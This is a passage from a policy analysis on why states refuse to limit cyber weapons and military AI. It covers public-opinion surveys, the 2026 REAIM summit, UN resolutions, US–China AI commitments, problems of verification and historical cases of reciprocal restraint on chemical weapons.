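| Its behaviour means it does not deserve talks | 22% | 22% |
| The US administration would negotiate poor terms | 19% | 13% |
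| There should be no treaty limits on US nuclear weapons | about 10% | about 10% |

Someone who wants no limits on the American arsenal would refuse any agreement to limit it, while someone who fears cheating might accept one if the rival could be trusted to comply. Fear of cheating was about three times as common as a wish for no limits in the Russian case, and nearly four times as common in the Chinese case. The comparison is rough because respondents could choose only one reason. Some who chose cheating might also have wanted to keep the weapons, and would then have refused even an honest partner. Some who expected poor terms might have worried that the rival would gain more from an agreement, which better verification would not fix.

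It is also unclear who gave these answers. Smetana and colleagues attribute them in one place to opponents of arms control and in another to their respondents. If only opponents answered, the figures for Russia come from about 140 people, of whom about 40 cited cheating and about 14 wanted no limits. If everyone answered, many of those who cited cheating must have supported talks anyway.

The American survey was part of a larger one that also covered Britain, France, Germany and Poland, with 5,002 respondents in all. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), more than 85 percent supported a new treaty with Russia and almost 90 percent supported one with China. More than a third in every country considered cheating the best argument against a treaty with Russia. The American paper reports only 29 percent, and the two publications may have calculated their percentages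 differently, but cheating was the leading objection in both. Yet most respondents did not see Russia's conduct towards Ukraine as a reason to refuse negotiations.

Other polls have found similar support. The University of Maryland found that more than eight in ten Americans wanted to keep having arms control treaties with Russia, and Republicans were about as favourable as Democrats.

Supporting negotiations is easier than accepting a particular treaty, however, and most people know little about the subject. Only 15 percent of the Americans in the 2023 survey were sure what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Once the researchers had described it, 94 percent called it important for American security. Opinions formed so quickly may also change quickly. In *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025), Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that the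 public relies on simple ideas about arms control, and that experts and politicians can therefore sway it by appealing to them. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* says they tested this with the five-country survey and an experiment on messages from experts and politicians in the United States and Britain.

In an experiment, Herzog and Baron showed some of their 1,219 American participants the US government's criticisms of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The criticisms increased opposition to the treaty, especially when they made specific points about security and institutions, but hardly changed people's dislike of nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to keep its cyber weapons could probably increase opposition to limits in the same way, by telling voters that rivals would cheat. Voters would then tell pollsters that they feared cheating,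 even if the government had other reasons for refusing limits.

### Do people object to cyber attacks?

States find it easier to give up a weapon that their citizens abhor. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found no such abhorrence of cyber weapons in the United States. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that China and Russia were at war with Japan over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States was considering an attack on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Participants compared ten pairs of possible attacks, which varied at random in target country, type of weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

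The number of deaths mattered most to respondents. When deaths and the chance of success were the same, they preferred cyber attacks to conventional ones, and both to cluster munitions. They liked chemical and biological weapons much less, and nuclear weapons least. When choosing between a nuclear attack with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to work, they chose the non-nuclear attack 76 percent of the time. On average, they neither approved nor disapproved of the cyber attacks.

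Americans may accept cyber attacks because they think of them as bloodless, and a deadly one could change that. Some experts whom Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed also expected a disastrous attack to make governments more willing to negotiate. For now, a government that refuses to limit cyber weapons probably faces less public anger than one that refuses to give up biological weapons. This weaker opposition might also make voters more willing to answer a rival's cyber weapons in kind than they were with biological and chemical weapons in 2018, though no one has compared the two directly. Allison and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel that was not fully representative. Their story was set after war had begun, so many participants could have favoured a peacetime limit while preferring a cyber attack to a bomb.

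Public willingness to punish an attacker also matters, because a promise of restraint is hard to enforce if the victim will not respond. The United States blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack, discovered in December 2020, which gave intruders access to several American government departments through updates to a widely used program. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon afterwards. More than 57 percent preferred a response other than an attack, and most of them chose sanctions. About 42 percent preferred to retaliate with a cyber or physical operation.

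Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a study in which 2,025 participants considered different cyberattacks and possible responses. In one comparison, intelligence agencies were 70 percent sure that China was responsible for one attack and 40 percent sure that Britain was responsible for another. The less certain the government was about who was responsible, the less participants supported retaliation.

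*Responding to uncertainty* also describes an experiment in which covertness (how certain the attribution was and when it came) affected support for retaliation more than any other factor. Support was high however much damage the attack had done. This seems to conflict with the SolarWinds poll, but the questions were different. Someone can support retaliation in principle and still prefer sanctions when offered a choice. SolarWinds was also a case of espionage, which people may think deserves a milder response.

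Secret attacks therefore make the victim's own public less willing to support a response, as well as making it hard to prove who was responsible. A government that expects this reluctance might doubt that it could enforce a limit, even if it were fairly confident that it could eventually identify a state that cheated.

### What is missing: experiments with officials

There seems to be no published experiment, including from 2025 or 2026, in which officials, military officers or legislators considered a limit on cyber weapons or AI while the researchers varied whether a rival would comply. This is the most important gap in the research, because these groups would negotiate, carry out or vote on a limit.

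Researchers have run experiments with policymakers on other questions. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) reports one with members of the British parliament and British and American government employees in policy roles. Participants read about crises in which their country might consider nuclear first use or retaliation, or in which other countries threatened each other with nuclear weapons. The researchers varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike. When public support was high, participants were notably more willing to endorse first use against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

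The experiment shows that researchers can recruit policymakers and that policymakers respond to the information in a hypothetical case. They would probably also respond to information about a rival's compliance, but how strongly is unknown. Surveys of the public are not a reliable guide, because officials who work with cyber weapons know more about their uses than most voters do and may have more to lose from a ban.

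### How to tell the two refusals apart

An experiment needs to offer people a specific limit and vary only what they believe about the rival to separate conditional from unconditional refusal. Suppose researchers describe a ban on cyber attacks against power grids to 1,000 officials, telling half that the rival is certain to comply and the other half that it will probably cheat. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second accept the ban.

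The 30 percent who refuse the ban even when the rival is certain to comply are refusing unconditionally. Acceptance falls from 70 percent when the rival is certain to comply to 25 percent when it is likely to cheat, so an estimated 45 percent are conditional refusers, who would accept the ban only if they could rely on the rival. The other 25 percent would accept it in either case. The estimate assumes that nobody accepts the ban only when the rival is likely to cheat, which seems reasonable.

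The margin of error on the 45 percent would be between five and six points with 500 officials in each group, and about 17 points with 50. Senior officials are hard to recruit, so a realistic study might show that both kinds of refusal exist but give only a rough estimate of how common each is. Researchers could get more information from fewer officials by asking each one about both cases, but the officials might then guess the study's purpose and try to look consistent.

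The main difficulty would be that officials who have spent years watching Russia or China may not accept, even for the sake of argument, that either is certain to comply. If a fifth of the conditional refusers in the example did not believe it, acceptance would fall from 70 to 61 percent, and unconditional refusal would appear to be 39 percent instead of 30. Researchers could reduce the error by explaining how the rival's compliance would be checked and then asking participants how likely they thought compliance was.

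Researchers could also vary the likelihood that rivals comply in steps. An official with the payoffs of the original assurance game would refuse the ban at 50 percent and accept it at 70, while one with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma played once would refuse at any level. Varying the harm from a breach as well would help distinguish officials who fear betrayal from those who value the weapons.

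Asking officials why they oppose a ban is a poor substitute for an experiment in which they are told that the rival is certain to comply. An official who simply wanted to keep the weapons could answer the question by saying that the rival would cheat. That reason would not be available in the experiment, so the official would have to reject the ban despite the rival's compliance.

### From opinion to policy

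Even a perfect survey of the public would not show why a state refuses a limit, because voters rarely decide such matters. Large majorities supported arms control, but New START still expired in February 2026. Public opinion can still influence governments. Smetana and colleagues credit public pressure with helping to bring about the test moratoria of the late 1950s and the partial test ban of 1963, and the experiment with British and American policymakers also suggests that the public has influence. But governments also influence the public, as Herzog and Baron found, so when the two agree it may be hard to tell which persuaded the other.

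Experts know much more than the public about why an agreement might fail, but most do not have to answer for the consequences, and few know what is in their country's arsenal. Those who do know are usually not free to say. When ten experts judge that governments lack political will, their judgment is an informed opinion about other people's motives. Those people's own choices would be stronger evidence.

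Many people shape a state's policy, and some of them can veto it. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) argues that presidents with a reputation for favouring disarmament have particular trouble persuading others that an arms reduction is safe, but can overcome this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Winning it can be expensive. While seeking the Senate's consent to New START in 2010, President Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

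A veto also means that a state can reject a limit regardless of what its rivals do, even when most of its leaders would accept the limit if rivals reciprocated. Suppose 60 of the 100 senators would approve a cyber treaty if they were sure that Russia and China would keep it, and 40 would vote against it regardless. Even with perfect verification, the treaty would fail because approval requires a two-thirds majority. An average of the senators' opinions would suggest that mistrust was the main obstacle, although removing it would not change the outcome.

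## Do governments apply the same reasoning to military AI?

Some governments say openly that they fear limiting their military AI while their rivals press ahead, a fear they seldom voice about cyber weapons at the United Nations. But what they have signed and refused to sign on military AI is only partly consistent with that fear.

### The summit in A Coruña

In February 2026, 85 countries sent delegations to the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. On 5 February, 35 of them signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). The number of signatories had reached 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. More states had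 endorsed the texts from the two earlier summits.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February | No | No |

The signatories of the 2026 text agreed on 20 principles. They affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". None of these commitments would require a state to give up weapons.

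Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. He said that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

The Netherlands signed anyway, as did Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state does better by refusing to cooperate, no matter what its rivals do, so the Dutch signature suggests that signers gave up very little. Ukraine's signature is better evidence, because Ukraine was fighting for its survival with battlefield robots and drones and would hardly have accepted principles that hampered its army.

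Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Communist Party committee's newspaper, *Beijing Daily*, also called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma in a commentary summarised by Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Military AI involves closely guarded secrets, so rules are very hard to verify, and each country worries that its adversaries will "free-ride" on its restraint or break their commitments.

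Jin gives other motives more space, though. In this account, the United States refused because rules could slow its deployment of AI and erode its lead, and because it would rather write rules with its allies than with China. China refused because the principles were vague and did nothing to offset the advantage of countries that had started earlier. Jin adds that China is catching up quickly and needs room to develop and deploy its own military AI. A Chinese newspaper is weak evidence of American motives, but its explanation of China's refusal is more informative, since China would still want room to catch up even if the United States kept every promise.

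China did not mention this motive in its official statement. Li Chijiang, who led its delegation, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not engage in an AI arms race, although it would keep introducing AI throughout its armed forces. China was therefore willing to say about as much on human control as the signatories did.

Strained relations between the United States and Europe may also have kept the number of signatures down. Several people at the summit told Reuters that the strain made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States would annex Greenland, and says the summit had also lost momentum because it was held later than planned. This may explain why some smaller allies held back, but it does not explain China's refusal, and most large European countries signed despite the same tensions. The Conversation's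 *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries hesitate.

### Why refuse a text that binds nobody?

Fear of cheating is a poor reason to reject a declaration that a state can abandon at any time. A government that found its rival ignoring the principles could change course the next day without having lost any weapons. In the assurance game described earlier, a state that restrains itself alone gets 0, so it must be two-thirds confident that its rival will reciprocate before it accepts a limit. If the ability to withdraw raised that payoff to 1.9, just below the 2 for mutual arming, the state would need to be only about 9 percent confident.

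The record of the three summits also fits this explanation badly. In 2024 the United States endorsed the text without China, which refused it despite the American endorsement. China may have doubted that the United States was sincere, but it had endorsed the 2023 text alongside the same American administration.

The United States changed its position between 2024 and 2026, after a change of president. In June 2026, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The order also requires the systems they field to be robust and controllable, and calls for clear lines of accountability. The United States thus adopted as national policy some of what it had declined to sign four months earlier. It seems to have objected less to the principles than to accepting them as a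 commitment to other countries. That November, Trump rejected global rules on AI altogether, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

A non-binding text can still have consequences. Other governments may quote it when they criticise a signatory, or use it as the starting point for a treaty. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised the summit process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even if they were non-binding. A democracy might also expect its own courts, legislators and military lawyers to hold it to the text while nobody held its rivals to it. That would be a real fear of non-reciprocity, and it is the best argument for taking Brekelmans's remark literally. But it does not explain why China refused, since Chinese courts and legislators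 are unlikely to hold the army to such a text.

According to RSIS, the drafters had already left out three of the five main recommendations made in September 2025 by a global commission set up through the REAIM process. The most demanding of the three was a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, would have restricted nobody, though they would have cost money.

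Many governments also simply want military AI. Israel used a program called Lavender to select targets in Gaza, and the United States used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help analyse data during its war with Iran. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes on Iran. Cyber attacks, by contrast, have rarely won concessions from rivals. If military AI is more useful than cyber weapons, more governments will refuse to limit it, regardless of what their rivals do.

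### Votes in New York and a decision in Geneva

In late 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions calling for more international scrutiny of the risks of military AI. The Conversation reports that they passed by overwhelming majorities, with the United States and Russia voting against.

The Assembly's main resolution on military AI that year, 80/58, came from the Netherlands and South Korea, which had sponsored a similar one, 79/239, in 2024. In it, states called for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. A government can't oppose these discussions out of fear that a rival will cheat, because they involve no promises. But it might expect the discussions to lead to rules that would bind it more than its rivals, or it might not want rules at all.

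Resolution 80/23 dealt with the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS records that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, and concludes that these states do not want anyone to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The United States and China had agreed a year earlier that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so neither can have objected to that principle. They were apparently unwilling to let the Assembly take up the subject.

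Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the conference did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

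Russia resists binding rules on autonomous weapons, although it insists that only binding rules can ensure compliance on cyber weapons. The same argument applies to autonomous weapons, which Russia has every reason to expect Ukraine and NATO to build. A government that mainly feared cheating would presumably want binding rules in both cases. But the United States is sure to refuse the cyber agreement Russia asks for, while a majority of states might accept binding rules on autonomous weapons.

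The American preference for a non-binding text is harder to interpret. A state has good reason to avoid a legal obligation if it expects to comply while others do not, but also if it wants no limits on its own conduct. The United States also rejects binding rules on cyber weapons, so its position is at least consistent.

The experts will first have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. An article in The Conversation, published six months before the Geneva decision, reported broad opposition to weapons that make decisions without human input, but no common definition of them. Governments feared that any definition they accepted could restrict their forces on the battlefield. Negotiators have had similar trouble defining a cyber weapon, and for both technologies a government can delay by disputing the definition, without admitting that it wants the weapon.

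### What the United States and China have promised each other

The United States and China have gone further bilaterally than in any larger forum. Their officials held talks on AI in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the May talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, as with earlier climate talks, while the United States focused on managing risks. The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

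Before Xi visited Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted to move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

The two governments' accounts of the result are almost identical. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used nearly the same words, except that it wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and expected the next round of talks "in November" instead of "by November". *U.S. And China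 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements.

China's account of the leaders' conversation went a little further. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that the two countries "can" jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi also told Trump that the two sides should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He was probably alluding to American export controls on advanced chips.

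Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts anything. According to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and they include no verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The channel was still being prepared in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and that the governments also planned to compare how they test advanced systems.

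Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described a further understanding in a television interview, which is the main source for its contents (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of major military actions.

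Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and plan supplies, and a rule covering every such decision would slow this work. A rule covering only major operations would probably change little, because generals are unlikely to let software start a war. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

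| Commitment | What it restricts | Agreed means of checking | AI-enabled cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | None | Not covered |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Nothing | None needed | Could be discussed |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | None needed | Could carry a warning or an explanation |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Major military action without a human | None announced | Unclear, and at most those that count as major military action |

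The 2024 and Shenzhen promises are thus the only ones that limit anything, and both concern how a government runs its own forces. Each government already has strong reasons to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever its rival does. Bessent made a similar point when he said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. He expected it to survive the race for AI supremacy, which is plausible because it requires each side to give up so little that it wants. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

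### Are AI-enabled cyber operations covered?

None of these commitments mentions cyber operations. An attack that blacked out a city might count as a major military action, but stealing files or secretly placing code in a port's computers almost certainly would not. An intelligence agency could also argue that its operations were not military. A person who launches an autonomous program is "involved" in the attack, even if the program then selects its own targets for a month.

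US and Chinese experts have suggested rules that would cover such operations more clearly. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes papers by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running unofficial dialogue. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim might not be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

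Sisson's rule would still allow any attack that a human had ordered. Jiang also wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare, which would limit targets in a way similar to what Washington and Beijing discussed in 2015 but failed to agree on. He wants both governments to share a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the term for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

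Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A phone call could prevent this, but Chinese officials did not take American calls in February 2023, when the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks China's system may need days to decide on a response, and an exchange between automated systems could be over by then.

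In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent, who announced the promise of human control, cited AI-enabled cyber attacks as a reason to compete. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. He therefore treated cyber attacks as a separate problem from human control.

### What a rival can observe

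AI is easier to monitor than cyber weapons during development, because training the most capable models takes large data centres. But a finished model is as easy to copy and hide as any other software.

| What a rival wants to know | Cyber weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the other side building them? | Very little to see | Chips and data centres visible, military purpose often not |
| Who is ahead? | Hard to estimate | Rivals can test released models but not secret ones |
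| What does the other side have ready? | Hidden, and disclosure can make it useless | Weapons such as drones visible, their software not |
| Has the other side broken a rule on use? | Damage visible, attacker often uncertain | Attack visible, human decision behind it not |

Rivals can also compare their strength in AI more easily than in cyber weapons. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. These figures are rough and describe commercial models, not military systems, but nobody publishes even rough figures for cyber arsenals.

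Monitoring chips would also be difficult. Mahmood estimates that China produces about 4 percent as much AI computing power as America, and reports that China gets most of what it uses from American chips that it has smuggled in or rents remotely. The owner of the data centre that houses rented chips can record who uses them. Nobody records where smuggled chips go, so a treaty based on counting chips would start with an unreliable total for China. China might also be reluctant to correct that total, since doing so would reveal how the smuggling works.

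The promise to keep humans in control is much harder to check. A piloted drone can look the same from outside as one that steers itself, and its owner could convert it from one to the other with a software update. To confirm that a human had approved a strike, an inspector would have to see the weapon's software and the army's command records. That information would also reveal how to defeat the weapon, and Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspections for this kind of reason. Even an accurate record of approval might be misleading, because people who work with an AI system for a long time tend to approve whatever it recommends.

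The United States and China have so far made promises, but neither can check whether the other is keeping them. They have not agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, though outsiders could check such a limit at least in part. Martin and Kelly's proposal for verifiable restraint on frontier AI is closer to that, and would require both countries to give up far more than their current promises do.

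If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite pattern, in which governments accept the limits they can verify and avoid the others. Instead, they seem to choose limits that require them to give up little. That is reasonable for a promise each side would want to keep anyway, but it is not evidence that better inspection alone would persuade either government to limit how powerful its AI can become.

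### Should Washington widen its lead before it bargains?

Some Americans think their country should get further ahead before it negotiates a serious limit. Mahmood, a columnist for Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, attributes this argument to unnamed "policy hawks" and policymakers in the United States. They would close loopholes in export controls and extend the American lead to as much as two years. China might then prefer a deal soon to an even more lopsided one later. Salib defends a similar strategy, in which the United States would use the threat of slowing China down to get a mutual deal.

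Mahmood doubts that the strategy would work, because past treaties on strategic weapons mostly came when the two sides were about equal. SALT II, START and New START, for example, set the same ceilings for Washington and Moscow. The exceptions came when one country decided that it could not win the competition and would do better to accept an inferior position, which is what the hawks hope will happen. In 1922 Japan agreed to a smaller battleship fleet than Britain's or America's, partly because it could not afford to outbuild them. Japan left the agreement in the 1930s, once it felt strong enough, which suggests that a weaker state may sign an unequal deal but keep it only while it remains weaker.

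A longer American lead can make China more or less willing to sign. Suppose Beijing assigns a value of 4 to a deal that Washington keeps, 2 to no deal, and 0 to a deal that Washington secretly breaks. If p is the chance that Washington keeps its word, Beijing should accept when 4p is at least 2, so p must be at least 1/2. Now suppose a longer American lead makes the race look worse for China, and the value of no deal falls to 1. Beijing should then accept if p is at least 1/4, which is the argument for waiting.

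But a longer lead may also make the deal less attractive. If the deal froze a two-year gap, Beijing might value it at 3 instead of 4. A breach by a rival so far ahead would do more damage, and might be worth −2 instead of 0. Beijing should then accept only when 3p − 2(1 − p) is at least 1, so p must be at least 3/5. Beijing would need more confidence in the United States than before, after several years of deliberate US efforts to hold China back.

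Washington might also have become less trustworthy. The further ahead it is, the less it has to fear if China retaliates by leaving the agreement, so the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated game would deter China but not the United States from cheating. This is the best argument against waiting, and it supports the Lawfare commentary's case for a truce between close rivals.

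Waiting for a 24-month lead could also take years. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months ahead, and tighter controls cut China's progress to half the American pace. The lead would grow by six months a year and reach 24 months in two years. If the laboratories are only six months ahead now, it would take three years. No limit would bind either country in the meantime. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition, citing the speed of AI development and the growing number of incidents with advanced systems.

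The controls may not hold China back for long enough either. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips the United States allows them to buy, because China is trying to build its own. If it succeeds, export controls will be much less effective, so Washington would do better to bargain before then. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, which would give Washington time to wait, but he has an interest in presenting the controls as effective.

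Lewis is sceptical of a cyber treaty and is also cautious about limits on AI. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he warns that China might enter negotiations to hamper American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms it proposed thresholds covering American weapons but not its own. In August 2026 he thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel the next month, but neither required it to give anything up, so his doubt about serious limits still stands.

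Lewis also argues that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. A longer American lead would make China more afraid of the United States without creating that shared sense of danger. In the RAND model of the AI race, restraint becomes attractive when both countries are afraid of the technology. After building a lead for two or three years, Washington would also have to convince Beijing that it was now willing to stop using that lead.

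## Which limits can a state accept when it does not trust its rival?

A state can limit its weapons without trusting its rival if the agreement requires little of the rival, or if the state would lose little if the rival cheated. Diplomats have used at least five designs that meet one of these conditions.

| Design | What it asks of the rival | What the state risks if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
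| Promise that lapses on breach | Restraint for as long as the state shows it too | The damage from the first attack |
| Limit on use only | Not to use the weapon, though it may keep it | Attack with weapons the rival kept legally |
| Entry into force when named states join | To join before anyone is bound | Nothing until all have joined, then the usual risk |
| Confidence-building measures | To talk and share some information | Being misled |
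| Unilateral restraint | Nothing | Whatever the weapon would have been worth |

A promise to spare hospitals from cyber attack is a good case for comparing designs for limits on cyber weapons. UN members already support such a promise as a voluntary norm, it would not require any state to give up a weapon, and few governments would openly defend breaking it, so a design that can't protect hospitals is unlikely to protect power grids.

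### A promise that lapses when the enemy breaks it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Its members "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this wording makes the Protocol a contract. A member has no obligations under it to non-members, and a member attacked with gas may respond with gas.

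Many governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical and bacteriological weapons only if their enemies also obeyed it. They did this through reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. Britain ratified in April 1930 on the condition that the ban would "cease to be binding on His Britannic Majesty" toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. The official Dutch treaty record, Tractatenblad's *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), shows that France had set the same condition in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1928. Spain accepted the Protocol "sous condition de réciprocité" (on condition of reciprocity). By 1970, 39 of the 85 parties had reservations, most of which reduced the ban to a promise not to use the weapons first (State Department, 1970).

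A government that joins on these terms does not have to predict what its enemy will do, as long as it can survive the first gas attack and has gas of its own to respond with.

A state might promise not to launch cyberattacks on an enemy's hospitals unless the enemy attacked one first. But the Geneva Conventions already protect hospitals in war and forbid attacking them in reprisal, so a promise that could lapse would be weaker than existing law. It would also be hard to tell whether the enemy had attacked first. Soldiers attacked with gas usually knew which army had used it, but a hospital's computers may stop working because of a foreign army, a criminal gang or an accident, and retaliating against the wrong country would harm its patients. A government could instead threaten sanctions for a proven attack, as the United States did to back the 2015 pledge with China against stealing trade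 secrets.

### How far did fear of retaliation prevent gas warfare?

Gas was important enough in the First World War that many people expected it in the Second, yet Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation was one reason. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) finds that this fear significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. But Germany also lacked the means to deliver many of its newest agents when the war began, won its early campaigns without them, and later ran short of raw materials.

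Two cases in which armies did use gas also suggest that retaliation mattered. Italy, which had ratified the Protocol without a reservation, gassed Ethiopian forces after invading in October 1935. Ethiopia had joined only that September and had no gas to respond with. Japan, which did not join until 1970, used chemical weapons in China, which also could not respond in kind.

American restraint towards Japan is harder to explain this way. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. Fear that a gas war in the Pacific would spread to Europe might explain American restraint until Germany surrendered in May 1945, but not in June, when American troops were still fighting in the caves of Okinawa.

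Fear of retaliation did not preserve other limits. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of non-military targets. States wanted to avoid all three at the start of the war. The limit on submarines collapsed soon after the fighting began, and the limit on bombing collapsed later, even though Britain and Germany could each retaliate in kind.

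Legro's explanation is military culture, a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. When an enemy accidentally breaches a limit on a weapon, a service tends to treat the breach as a reason to escalate if the weapon is part of its preferred way of fighting, and to overlook it if the service dislikes the weapon. Price and Tannenwald add that legal and moral opposition to gas had helped keep armies from adopting it as a standard weapon, so the stigma was partly why they were unprepared for gas warfare.

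*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 24 percent favoured using gas against Japan first, and another 67 percent favoured using it only in retaliation, so most supported restraint only as long as the enemy showed it. Soldiers exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons. However, enlisted men did not decide whether gas would be used.

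Fear of retaliation was probably an important reason for the restraint between Germany and the Western Allies, but it explains little of the American restraint towards Japan. A promise that depends on retaliation also gives little protection to a country that cannot retaliate.

### Limits on use that leave possession free

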